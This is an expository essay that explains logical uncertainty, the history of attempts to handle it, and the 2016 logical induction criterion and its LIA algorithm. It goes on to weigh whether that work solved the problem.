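# Did Logical Induction Solve the Problem of Logical Uncertainty?

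## What logical uncertainty is, and what it would mean to solve it

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth already follows from what one knows, because one has not worked it out. The usual examples are a distant digit of π, the output of a long computation, and an unproved conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis. People believe such claims to varying degrees, but standard probability theory requires them to be certain of everything that follows from what they know. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), written by five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a standard for these beliefs. Very roughly, no betting strategy that a reasonably fast program can carry out should win unlimited amounts from the reasoner at limited risk. The paper also proves that a computer program can meet this standard. Whether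 that solves the problem of logical uncertainty depends a good deal on what one takes the problem to be.

### A digit of π and a coin

Imagine a computer with one input wire and one output wire, running an algorithm that an onlooker knows completely. She can still be unsure of the output for two reasons. The output may depend on the input, which was set by a coin toss she did not see. She can't work out how the coin landed by thinking, so she has to look, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising her beliefs when she does. Or the computer may be calculating whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which she has never worked out. In that case there is nothing in the world for her to look at, but she can become certain by thinking for long enough.

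Garrabrant and colleagues use the same digit to show why ordinary probability cannot express the second kind of doubt. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose φ is true. The digit can be calculated from the definition of π, so φ is a theorem, and a theorem follows from any premise. In particular, "1+1=2" implies φ. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), since B holds in every case where A does. Anyone who obeys this rule must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of "1+1=2", which means giving φ a probability of 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the denial of φ forces the probability of φ to 0. She cannot tell which of these two values is right without calculating the digit. Most people who don't know the digit would give φ a probability of 10%, which breaks the rule in either case.

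That 10% seems reasonable. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016) defends a similar figure for a much more remote digit of π, the 10^100th, which nobody has the computing power to reach. Yuan gives each of the ten possible values a probability of about a tenth, although nothing about the digit is random and nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly spread in the long run. Number theorists routinely make similar estimates. Before anyone has tried any divisors, a reasonable guess for the chance that a very large number N is prime is 1/ln N. Mathematicians can also change their minds about a conjecture because of evidence that doesn't prove it. In the discussion below Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield quotes the topologist John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture. According to Morgan, experts had no agreed view of it until William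 Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture, and evidence for the broader claim, with no direct bearing on Poincaré's, persuaded them that both were true.

### Coherence, and a bookie who can calculate

A set of probabilities is coherent when it agrees with the laws of probability and of logic. Yuan gives three conditions for sentences in a formal language: a trivially true sentence gets probability 1; equivalent sentences get equal probabilities; and Pr(A) equals Pr(A and B) plus Pr(A and not B). Once a reasoner accepts a set of axioms as certain, every sentence that the axioms prove is equivalent, for her, to a trivial truth, so every theorem gets probability 1, including those that nobody has yet proved. This is logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what she believes. The philosopher Ellery Eells stated it as two conditions, that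 all logical truths have probability 1 and that the probabilities of logically incompatible claims add up. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), he considered it a very unrealistic description of any scientist.

A coherent reasoner can still be uncertain about some sentences. A theorem that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman shows that coherent probabilities amount to a probability distribution over the models of the axioms, that is, over the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. She can therefore be uncertain only about sentences that hold in some models and fail in others. If she accepts Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, she can doubt that the axioms are consistent, because the sentence expressing their consistency varies between models, but she must be certain of every digit of π, because each digit is the same in all of them. More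 computing power would not, in general, remove her uncertainty. Garriga Alonso (2018), in *Logical Induction*, the abstract of a talk at Cambridge, points out that no program running in finite time can assign 1 to every true mathematical claim and 0 to every false one.

The main reason not to drop the laws of probability is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed around the 1930s. It treats a probability as a price. Someone who gives a claim 30% should be willing to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that are each fair by the bettor's own probabilities but together lose her money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows, for each law, how a bookie can exploit anyone who breaks it. If her probability for some claim is 1.1, he sells her the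 ticket for $1.10, and it can never pay more than $1. If she prices a logical truth at 90 cents, he buys the ticket from her for that amount, and she owes him $1 in every possible circumstance.

That last recipe works for π. The reasoner puts φ at 10%, and the bookie has calculated the digit. If it is a 7, he buys a ticket from her for 10 cents and collects $1. If it is anything else, he sells her one for 10 cents and never pays out. Either way her loss is guaranteed in the sense the argument needs, because there is no possible world in which she wins the bet. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Eells with the observation that a bookie can make a Dutch book on de Finetti's terms if he knows just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't.

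A bookie who has peeked at a coin will win his bets on it, but the same bets would have lost if the coin had landed the other way, so they are not a Dutch book, and losing them does not make the bettor irrational. The digit of π could not have been different, so the bets on it are a Dutch book. The Dutch book argument was meant to separate people whose beliefs are defective from people who merely lack information, but it counts every reasoner with finite time as defective.

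Some philosophers accept that result. They keep logical omniscience as a requirement on the ideally rational person and count the rest of us as falling short. But this doesn't help anyone who falls short. A person who puts φ at 10% and a person who puts it at 95% for no reason are both incoherent, and the same bookie could exploit both, but one of them is obviously doing better. A theory of logical uncertainty has to explain the difference.

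### From Good to MIRI

The statistician I. J. Good had seen the difficulty by 1950. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), he called a body of beliefs reasonable if no contradiction can be derived from it using logic and probability theory, and he proposed to treat any body of beliefs as reasonable until shown otherwise. This allows for a limited reasoner who holds a contradiction she has not yet found. The book has a short section on degrees of belief in mathematical theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem to Good and credit him with the first attempt to weaken coherence so that a limited reasoner could satisfy it.

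In 1967 Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, pointed out that someone who must bet on a remote digit of π has to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory. The theory requires this even when the computing costs more than the prize is worth. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 1967) took up Savage's question and proposed, in effect, that the laws of probability should bind a person only so far as she knows the logical facts they rest on. She need not give a claim φ at least as high a probability as "1+1=2" until she has established that "1+1=2" implies φ. This frees her from the wasteful computation, but the relaxed rule does not favour 10% over 95% for a claim she has not yet proved. Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open the more interesting question of what her probability should be before she has the proof.

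Philosophers of science reached the same problem from a different starting point. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that scientists often support a new theory with old facts. Einstein's theory of gravitation gained support from a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about long before. But if the evidence E is already certain, then Pr(E) = 1, and the laws of probability give Pr(T | E) = Pr(T) for any theory T, so old evidence can never support a theory. The natural reply is that physicists did learn something new, which is that the theory *accounts for* the drift. This is a logical fact, so only a reasoner who is not logically omniscient can learn it.

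Daniel Garber built a formal version of the reply in 1983. He added new basic sentences such as "A implies B" to the language and let a person give them almost any probabilities, as long as she was certain of B whenever she was certain of both A and "A implies B". Garber's reasoner is still omniscient about the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and the theory gives her no guidance on the rest. Garber himself noted that the rule is so weak it would also hold if "implies" meant "and". Eells thought the general strategy was sound but its execution was inadequate.

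Corfield's discussion of old evidence includes an example of applying Bayes' theorem to a logical fact. Suppose you have derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend tells you that when the height is set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring, but not that your formula agreed with it. If the formula is right, it was certain to agree. Suppose there was also a probability of 0.1 that it was wrong and agreed anyway. Then the probability of agreement was 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and your confidence should rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. So Bayes' theorem works on logical facts as long as you are allowed to doubt them. But the 0.5 and the 0.1 are guesses, and probability theory has no standard for judging whether they are good ones.

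MIRI approached the subject through computing. In "Questions of Reasoning under Logical Uncertainty", which MIRI announced in *New report* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein described a typical reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but not what the program will output. They held that most practical reasoning is partly of this kind and that "no satisfactory theory" of it existed. They wanted one as groundwork for building highly reliable artificial reasoners. Such reasoning can require taking a logical impossibility seriously. A program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis will either find one or not. One of those outcomes is logically impossible, but a person is still right to prepare for both.

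### Working from lists

By 2016 the problem had been in print for over sixty years, yet Garrabrant and colleagues still wrote that a major obstacle was that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". When people are uncertain about a coin, we can compare their beliefs with what a perfect reasoner would believe given the same evidence. This comparison doesn't help with a digit of π, because a perfect reasoner would know the digit and give any claim about it a probability of 1 or 0. We therefore have no ideal to approximate that would assign such a claim a probability of 10%.

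Researchers drew up lists of desiderata, properties that a good reasoner should intuitively have. One is that, when nothing better is available, a claim's probability should match the rate at which similar claims turn out true. For example, the claim that a distant digit of π has a particular value should get 10%. Another concerns a program whose output for the input 7 might be 0 or might be 1. Well before she can run the program, a good reasoner should see that these outcomes exclude each other and give them probabilities that total at most 1. Requiring only that her beliefs eventually be correct would allow her to be 100% sure of both outputs until the program finished.

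A list of this kind can be used to rule out bad proposals. In *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*, a discussion of the Soares and Fallenstein report on the web forum LessWrong, one contributor described the desiderata as a litmus test for whether an idea was worth looking into. A list can also reveal demands that conflict. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and co-authors published a way of assigning probabilities to sentences that had many attractive properties, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that no program could even approximate it. MIRI's researchers met a milder conflict just before logical induction. One of their methods respected logical relationships between claims before the claims were proved, and another learned frequencies like the 10%, but according to MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, they had found it difficult to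 get both at once.

Meeting a list of criteria cannot show that the problem is solved. The intuitions about good reasoning behind the list may be wrong or incomplete, and a method could meet every criterion and still be useless to anyone who needs an answer by a deadline.

### Three meanings of "solved"

In the weakest sense, solving the problem means proving that some procedure a computer could run, however long it takes, has all the desired properties at once. After Sawin and Demski's result, nobody could take the existence of such a procedure for granted. A theorem can settle whether one exists, leaving only the question of whether the properties in the theorem are the ones people wanted.

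A correct standard would go further and specify which probabilities are rational for a reasoner with limited computing power, as coherence does for a reasoner without limits. For Yuan, such a standard concerns how an ideal but computationally limited mathematician *ought* to think; he leaves the question of how mathematicians actually think largely to cognitive science. No theorem can by itself establish that a standard is correct. People judge a standard by its consequences, and it can fail either by accepting a reasoner whose beliefs are absurd for as long as anyone could care about, or by rejecting one whose beliefs are fine. Philosophers kept looking for such a standard after 2016. For instance, Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) sets out to build a decision theory on everyday standards of rationality, which do not require logical omniscience.

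Savage's bettor, by contrast, needs a usable method. She has an afternoon to decide how to bet money on a particular digit, and she wants a probability worth acting on and some idea of whether further calculation would be worthwhile. A usable method can exist without an agreed standard for judging it, or the reverse. The 1/ln N rule for primes is usable today, though there is no agreed general account of why such a probability is the rational one to hold. A standard might also be exactly right even though every procedure that meets it takes longer than the age of the universe.

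Garrabrant and colleagues were fairly careful about which of these they claimed. They proved that a computable procedure exists. They believed that their criterion "captures a portion" of what good reasoning about logical facts is, and they called their work as a whole a partial solution. They explicitly did not claim a usable method, because their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, has no way to choose what to reason about, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

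## The logical induction criterion and the algorithm that meets it

The bookie in the Dutch book argument may know any logical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the bets but allow only bookies that are reasonably fast programs. They count losses against the reasoner only if the bookie's winnings can grow without limit while its own risk stays fixed. Defining this precisely takes some care, mostly because a bet on an unproved sentence needs a value before anyone knows who has won it.

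### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

On each day n = 1, 2, 3, ..., the reasoner assigns a price P_n(φ), between 0 and 1, to each sentence φ of a formal language such as that of Peano arithmetic. A share in φ is the $1 ticket of the Dutch book argument, and P_n(φ) is both her probability for φ on day n and the price at which she will buy or sell shares in it. The sequence of price lists is a market, though she alone sets the prices and takes the other side of every trade. The only condition on the lists is that a program can compute them.

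Writing down the prices separates what she already believes from what she could work out. Most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a long sum of ones is.

New theorems come from a deductive process, a program that produces a finite list D_n of proved sentences on each day n and never removes a sentence. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. The list grows slowly, and the reasoner has to price sentences sensibly well before they appear on it.

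A share in an unlisted sentence may turn out to be worth $1 or nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues value it using worlds, which are assignments of true or false to every sentence in the language. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly, so exactly one of φ and not-φ is true in it. This test is very weak because it treats a sentence that begins "for every x" as a single block with no parts. A plausible world can therefore make "for every x, x+0=x" true and "5+0=5" false until the deductive process lists a theorem that connects them. On early days, some plausible worlds also make the 87,653rd digit of π both a 7 and an 8.

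The test is weak so that a program can carry it out. For any finite set of sentences, a program can check whether an assignment of true and false agrees with D_n, but no program can check in general whether an assignment agrees with all of arithmetic. A reasoner that could do this would already be logically omniscient.

### Traders, and why they must respond smoothly

The bookies in this framework are called traders. A trader is a program that takes the day's number n and writes a strategy for that day. The strategy lists some sentences, each with a formula that gives the number of shares to buy as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. A negative number means selling. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write the strategy grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n^3.

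Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 90 cents, "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about primes, at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares in the first sentence and sells three in the second and one in the third. This costs 4 × $0.90 − 3 × $0.05 − $0.98 = $2.47. Once the deductive process has listed "1+1=2", the four shares are worth $4 in every plausible world and the three it sold in "1+1≠2" are worth nothing. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader owes $1 on it and is 53 cents ahead. If the conjecture is false, the trader is $1.53 ahead. Until "1+1=2" is listed, the purchase still counts as risky, because some plausible worlds make the sentence false, and in the worst of these the trader is down $6.47.

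The formulas in a strategy may combine prices and fractions only by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two quantities, and dividing in a way that never divides by zero. These operations are continuous, so a small enough change in prices changes the order by as little as you like. Traders therefore cannot follow a rule like "buy if the price is below 0.5, otherwise sell", because the order would jump at 0.5.

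The restriction is needed because of a sentence χ that amounts to "my price today is below 0.5". Logicians can build such self-referring sentences in arithmetic. If the reasoner prices χ below 0.5, it is true and a share pays $1, so a buyer gains more than 50 cents. If she prices it at 0.5 or above, it is false, and a seller keeps at least 50 cents. A trader that could follow the jumping rule would therefore win at least 50 cents on χ whatever price she set. With a new sentence of this kind every day, it could exploit any reasoner, so no prices would meet the criterion.

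A continuous trader can follow almost the same rule. It might buy one share at any price up to 0.49, sell one at any price from 0.51 up, and change its trade linearly in between, so that it buys half a share at 0.495. Any strategy that moves continuously from buying to selling must make no trade at some price, and for this trader that price is 0.50. The reasoner can set the price at 0.50 and lose nothing to the trader. One can think of a continuous trader as seeing prices with limited precision.

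Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of sentences, one for each day n, in which the sentence χₙ is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. They prove that for any reasoner that meets their criterion, the day-n price of χₙ approaches 0.5 as n grows. If the threshold is 0.8 instead, the prices approach 0.8. The prices end up so close to the threshold that an efficient trader can't profit from guessing which side of it they are on.

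### Exploitation and the criterion

Suppose the reasoner prices a sentence φ at 0.30 and its negation at 0.50. One share of each costs 80 cents in total. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the pair is always worth $1, and the buyer is 20 cents ahead before anything about φ has been proved. If the prices never change, a trader that buys the pair every day is $20 ahead after 100 days and $200 ahead after 1,000, and it is never behind in any plausible world.

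A trader's net worth at the end of each day is the total value of its cash and shares, calculated in every world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the prices if, across all days and plausible worlds, its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains have no limit.

Prices normally move, and a trader that kept buying the pair after the two prices summed to more than $1 would lose money. A trader can avoid this by buying g shares of each sentence, where g is the gap, 1 − P_n(φ) − P_n(not-φ). With the prices above, g is 0.2, so the trader pays 16 cents for holdings worth 20 cents and gains 4 cents, or g². If the prices sum to more than $1, g is negative, so the trader sells and again gains g². It never loses money, and its total gain is the sum of the squares of the daily gaps. The reasoner escapes exploitation only if this sum stays finite, so the gap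 must approach zero. She can still have a gap of 0.2 for a thousand days, losing $40 to this trader, as long as she eventually closes it.

None of this requires anyone to prove or disprove φ. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two sentences, φ and ψ, where "φ or ψ" is provable but neither sentence is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10, even though neither bet will ever pay out.

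A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits the prices. Any such sequence is a logical inductor. In slides from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues require that, for every polynomial-time trader, if its lowest plausible worth stays above minus infinity, its highest plausible worth stays below plus infinity. The choice of polynomial time is mostly a convenience, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work, that it is not crucial to the definition. A tighter limit on the traders makes the logical inductor less capable but faster to run.

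The bookie who has calculated the 87,653rd digit of π while the reasoner still prices "it is a 7" at 10 cents can be an efficient trader, since a program can contain the digit as a constant. If the digit is a 7, he buys a share and wins 90 cents. That would have been a Dutch book, but one win of 90 cents is not exploitation. If the reasoner kept the price at 10 cents after the deductive process had settled the digit, he could buy a share every day at no risk, and that would be exploitation. So a reasoner who meets the criterion can start at 10 cents but cannot keep that price for ever.

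### How LIA sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor, even though there are infinitely many efficient traders and nobody can tell in advance which of them will do well. Their proof constructs such an inductor, called LIA, which simulates the traders and sets each day's prices to keep them from exploiting the market. LIA has three parts, called Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

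LIA first lists all efficient traders. It goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial, treating each pair as a trader. On day n, it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, the trader makes no trades that day. This time limit ensures that every trader on the list is efficient. However, many of them have no limit on how much they can lose.

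*Budgeter* deals with these. It takes a trader and a whole number b, and produces a copy of the trader that can never be more than $b down in any plausible world. The copy makes the same trades as the original until one would take it past that limit. Budgeter then shrinks that trade to fit, and the copy makes no trades after that day. For example, suppose the budget is $10, the trader is already $7 down in its worst plausible world, and a new order could lose another $6 in that world. The copy has only $3 left, so it places half the order and then stops trading. Budgeter can calculate this because the trader's orders so far involve only finitely many sentences, which leaves finitely many cases to check.

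By definition, a trader that exploits the prices has bounded losses. If b is a whole number larger than that bound, the copy with budget b never reaches its limit, so it makes the same trades and exploits the prices too. LIA isn't given a large enough b for each trader, so it uses copies with every whole-number budget.

*TradingFirm* combines all the copies of all the traders into one trader. The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^(-k-b), and the firm places that fraction of the copy's orders. Trader k joins only on day k, so the firm contains finitely many traders on any day. Each trader has infinitely many copies, but those with very large budgets are not yet near their limits and all place the same order, so LIA can add up their orders in one step.

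Even if every copy loses its whole budget, the firm loses at most $2, the sum of b × 2^(-k-b) over all k and b. Each copy's weight is fixed, so if a single copy makes unlimited gains, the firm does too. Suppose that trader 3 exploits the prices and never risks as much as $10. Its copy with a budget of 10 has a weight of 2^(-13), or 1/8,192. When that copy is a million dollars ahead in some plausible world, the firm's share of the gain is about $122, and all the other copies together can have lost at most $2. Trader 3 misses the first two days, but this changes its results by a limited amount at most.

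*MarketMaker* then looks for prices at which the firm can't make money. The firm's order for the day depends on the day's prices, which haven't been set yet, so MarketMaker is given the order as a formula. A simple rule for adjusting prices shows that suitable prices exist. The rule takes any set of prices between 0 and 1 and adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, stopping at 0 or 1. The rule is continuous because the traders are, and it always produces another set of prices between 0 and 1, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, any sentence the firm is buying must already be priced at $1, since otherwise the rule would have raised its price. Similarly, any sentence the firm is selling must be priced at $0. A share is worth at least $0 and at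 most $1 in every world, so the firm can't gain by buying at $1 or selling at $0.

On day 2, for example, the firm contains only two traders. Suppose both trade a single sentence with price p. Trader 1 values the sentence at 0.8 and orders 0.8 − p shares, while trader 2 values it at 0.2 and orders 0.2 − p. If no budgets have run out, the weights of all trader 1's copies add up to 1/2 and those of trader 2's copies to 1/4. The firm's total order is zero when (0.8 − p)/2 + (0.2 − p)/4 = 0, which gives p = 0.6. At that price, after weighting, trader 1 buys a tenth of a share and trader 2 sells a tenth. According to the slides, the traders mostly trade with each other and don't get much of the reasoner's money.

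The exact fixed point might involve numbers that a program can't write down, so MarketMaker uses a close approximation. It goes through every possible list of fractional prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^(-n) on day n in any world. Small changes in prices make only small changes in the firm's gains, so there is always such a list near the fixed point and the search always ends, though it can take an extremely long time. The list it finds becomes LIA's prices for the day, and any sentence the firm doesn't trade gets a price of 0.

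The firm gains at most $1/2 on day 1, $1/4 on day 2, $1/8 on day 3, and so on, so its total gain stays below $1 in every world. If an efficient trader exploited LIA's prices, one of that trader's budgeted copies would too, and the firm's gains would have no limit, which contradicts this bound. So no efficient trader exploits LIA's prices, and LIA meets the criterion.

LIA starts with no mathematical knowledge and has no rule for learning from a new theorem. It uses the deductive process only in Budgeter's check of which worlds are still plausible. In effect, it receives a series of messages such as "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true". Suppose that one trader keeps buying shares in true sentences and another keeps selling them. Before the proofs arrive, each has lost money in some plausible worlds. When a sentence is proved, the worlds in which the buyer lost on it are ruled out,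 but the worlds in which the seller lost remain. The seller's losses therefore mount up, and its copies stop trading, starting with those on the smallest budgets. Once it has lost $B, where B is a whole number, only copies with budgets above B are left, and their weights add up to 2^(-k-B). Each further dollar lost halves its influence on the prices. A trader with a limit on its losses always keeps at least some fixed weight, so LIA's prices have to accommodate it over time.

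### Theorems that are easy to list

To prove that logical inductors have some good property, Garrabrant and colleagues usually assume that the prices lack it and then describe an efficient trader that would exploit them. Such a proof relies only on the criterion, so it applies to every logical inductor, including LIA.

Suppose a very slow computer program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although there is no general proof that it always will. Let φ_n be the claim that its output for input n is 0, 1 or 2. Each φ_n can be proved by running the program on n. Writing φ_n down is quick, but proving it may take a very long time. Provability induction is the theorem that if an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, then P_n(φ_n), the probability a logical inductor assigns to φ_n on day n, approaches 1 as n grows. In this example, a logical inductor is nearly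 certain of φ_n by day n for large n, however long the program takes to run.

Suppose instead that the price of φ_n on day n was below 0.9 for infinitely many n. A trader could wait for one of those days, buy a share for less than 90 cents, and hold it until the deductive process proved the sentence. The share would then be worth $1 in every plausible world, a gain of more than 10 cents, and the trader could repeat this with the next underpriced theorem. It would keep its risk below $1 by never holding more than one share in an unproved sentence. The proofs might take longer and longer to arrive, but the definition of exploitation has no time limit, so the total gains would eventually exceed any bound. The same argument works for 0.99 or any other number below 1.

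The full proof has two refinements. The trader can't switch sharply from buying to not buying at 90 cents, so it reduces its order gradually over a small range of prices. It also has to check whether the last sentence it bet on has been proved, which could take longer than an efficient trader is allowed. So on day n it spends only n steps on each check, and if it runs out of time, it assumes the sentence is still unproved. This can delay its next purchase, but it eventually notices every proof.

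A logical inductor's lead over the deductive process can be as large as you like. The slides use a sentence G(n) that amounts to "I have no proof of 2^n characters or fewer". Any other computable function could replace 2^n. If the theory is consistent, G(n) is a theorem whose shortest proof has at least 2^n characters, but writing down G(n) takes a number of steps roughly proportional to log n. If the deductive process lists proofs in order of length, G(100) will not appear before day 2^100. For all large enough n, a logical inductor must price G(n) near 1 by day n, but the theorem does not specify how large n has to be.

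Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's dealings with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced remarkable formulas, often without rigorous proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy had good reason to believe new ones he could not yet prove.

### Digits that nobody can predict

By day n, an efficient trader has time to calculate the nth digit of π, so a logical inductor will eventually get those digits right. To pick digits that traders can't calculate in time, Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value at n = 4 is far too large to write out. Let φ_n be the claim that the digit of π at the position given by the function's value at n is a 7. Each φ_n is easy to state, and a computer could determine whether it is true given enough time, but no trader can do so by direct calculation on day n.

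A sequence like this is pseudorandom with frequency 10% if 10% of its claims are true in the long run, and if the same holds for every infinite selection that an efficient rule can make from it. The rule may depend continuously on the market's prices, and it may include a claim partially, with a weight between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a sequence of sentences is easy to list, each sentence can be proved or disproved, and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, then P_n(φ_n) approaches p. For claims about the distant digits of π, the price approaches 10 cents. Each claim's price stays near 10 cents only while the digit is too hard to compute, and it eventually goes to $0 or $1.

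The trader in this proof buys φ_n whenever its day-n price is 7 cents or less, again never holding more than one share's worth of unsettled claims. It cannot identify the true claims in advance, but it selects them by an efficient rule, so if the price is that low infinitely often, by assumption about 10% of its purchases will be true. For every 1,000 shares it buys, it pays at most $70 and collects about $100. It might lose money at first, but eventually the proportion of winning shares stays close enough to 10% for its gains to keep growing, so its losses are bounded. If the price were too high infinitely often, a trader that sold would profit in the same way.

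Provability induction is a special case of this result. If every sentence in a sequence is a theorem, then any selection from it contains only true sentences, so the sequence counts as pseudorandom with frequency 100% and its prices must approach 1.

The result applies to π only if no efficient rule can find a pattern in its distant digits, which nobody has proved. If an efficient rule picked out places where 30% of the digits were 7s, a trader could use it to buy at 10 cents and would keep making money until the prices at those places rose.

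## The argument that the criterion solves the problem

The argument that logical induction solved the problem rests on three claims. First, a reasoner with limited computing power should be judged by how hard it is to exploit, and the logical induction criterion states this standard correctly. Second, a computer program can meet the criterion. Third, the properties people had wanted from good reasoning follow from it. If all three are true, the criterion does for limited reasoners what coherence does for unlimited ones, even if it does not help someone who needs a probability for a digit of π by a deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues argue for each claim but do not conclude that the problem is solved.

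### What people claimed in 2016

Garrabrant and colleagues called their work a partial solution. They wrote that it does not solve all the problems of reasoning with limited deduction, "far from it", and described LIA as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, Nate Soares, one of Garrabrant's co-authors, presented it as a new model of limited reasoning and mentioned that the algorithm is inefficient. A month later, MIRI (2016) told newsletter readers in one sentence about an algorithm that learns to assign "reasonable probabilities" to mathematical, empirical and self-referential claims, without mentioning that it is inefficient.

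Andrew Critch, another of the five, went a little further in slides on the work of Garrabrant and colleagues, writing that he had not expected logical induction to be "solved" in this way for at least a decade. Another slide may explain his quotation marks. For rational choice and for probability theory, it lists a few axioms that suffice to make a reasoner ideal, but for logical uncertainty the same column contains three question marks.

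The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2016) wrote on his blog that the paper takes "direct aim" at the question of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. He called it sophisticated and hoped that mathematicians, economists and others would read it, but he did not say whether it had answered the question. His earlier argument that complexity theory must play a part in logical uncertainty had helped inspire the work, so he was a friendly reader.

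The boldest claim came from an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, which originally credited Garrabrant and colleagues with "the first formal account" of how to reason under logical uncertainty. A later version correctly drops this claim. Hacking and Garber had given formal accounts decades before, and in 2012 Abram Demski published a computable procedure whose probabilities become coherent in the limit. The 2016 procedure was the first computable one to have so many of the desired properties at once.

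### Is being hard to exploit the right standard?

The standard is attractive because it keeps the Dutch book argument's link between bad beliefs and losing bets without requiring anyone to know every theorem. In his slides, Critch gives an example of what such a standard should deliver. Someone who has thought for a minute about whether the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 might say 10%, and after a day's work she might say 1%. Starting at 50% would have been worse, and Critch wanted a principled theory that explained why.

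The criterion guarantees this only for a reasoner's repeated behavior. If she kept giving 50% to an endless series of such claims, each too hard to calculate in time, a trader who sold them to her could win an unlimited amount of money. The criterion doesn't rule out a 50% price for a single claim on a single day, because changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days still leaves it a logical inductor.

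The physicist Matt Leifer, commenting below Aaronson's post, rejected the project. He considers logical omniscience a pseudo-problem that comes from misreading the Dutch book argument. He argues that a rational person refuses a bet that she *believes* is sure to lose, so a mathematician can bet on the Riemann hypothesis without being irrational, whether or not it is a theorem. The laws of probability then bind her only as far as she accepts the logical relations behind them. For example, someone guessing the color of the next car may treat "it is red" and "it is green" as exclusive and add their probabilities, until she sees a red car with green stripes. Leifer thinks the 2016 work describes one structure of belief under which it makes sense to reason inductively about mathematics, but he does not think anyone is obliged to have beliefs of that structure.

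Another commenter answered with Cox's theorem, which derives the laws of probability from a few requirements on any numerical measure of plausibility that extends ordinary logic. Although the theorem doesn't involve bets, it also leads to logical omniscience, so reinterpreting the betting argument doesn't remove the difficulty. But Leifer had already said he would accept the damage to standard probability theory.

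His position is close to Hacking's, and on both views giving a remote digit a probability of 95% for no reason is not in itself a mistake. Anyone who agrees has no use for the logical induction criterion and should reject the argument at its first step. But if it is a mistake, we need a standard that rules it out, and resistance to efficient betting programs is a natural candidate.

### Weaker criteria and universal ones

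Even so, the criterion has several possible versions, and none is obviously *the* rational one. One version would tighten the time limit on traders. In another, which Garrabrant and colleagues suggest, traders never see the prices and instead sample truth values for sentences, with frequencies set by the reasoner's probabilities.

The criterion may also be too strict, which would be more awkward. Take a language whose only basic sentences are "toss 1 was heads", "toss 2 was heads" and so on, and a deductive process that never lists anything. The reasoner always prices every sentence as if the coin were fair. Her prices are coherent, so no bookie could make a classical Dutch book against her. But suppose that on each day n a trader buys one share in "the first n tosses were all heads", at a price of 2^(-n). The trader never spends more than $1 in total. No proof ever rules out the world in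 which every toss was heads. In that world, the trader is more than $999 ahead after a thousand days, and its gains have no limit. By definition, the trader exploits the reasoner, so she fails the criterion, although none of those shares ever pays out.

It is hard to see what she did wrong. Prices that never change can meet a weaker version of the criterion. Sam Eisenstat, whom Garrabrant and colleagues thank in their paper, did most of the work on a proof about how the two versions are related. The proof is unpublished, and the result is known from an informal description given from memory, which may leave out some technical conditions, so any argument that relies on it is provisional.

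A method here is a rule that turns whatever the deductive process has listed so far into prices. It meets a criterion *universally* if it meets it for every possible deductive process. According to the result, any method that universally meets the weaker criterion also universally meets the original one. The two criteria differ only when a method is tested on a single deductive process.

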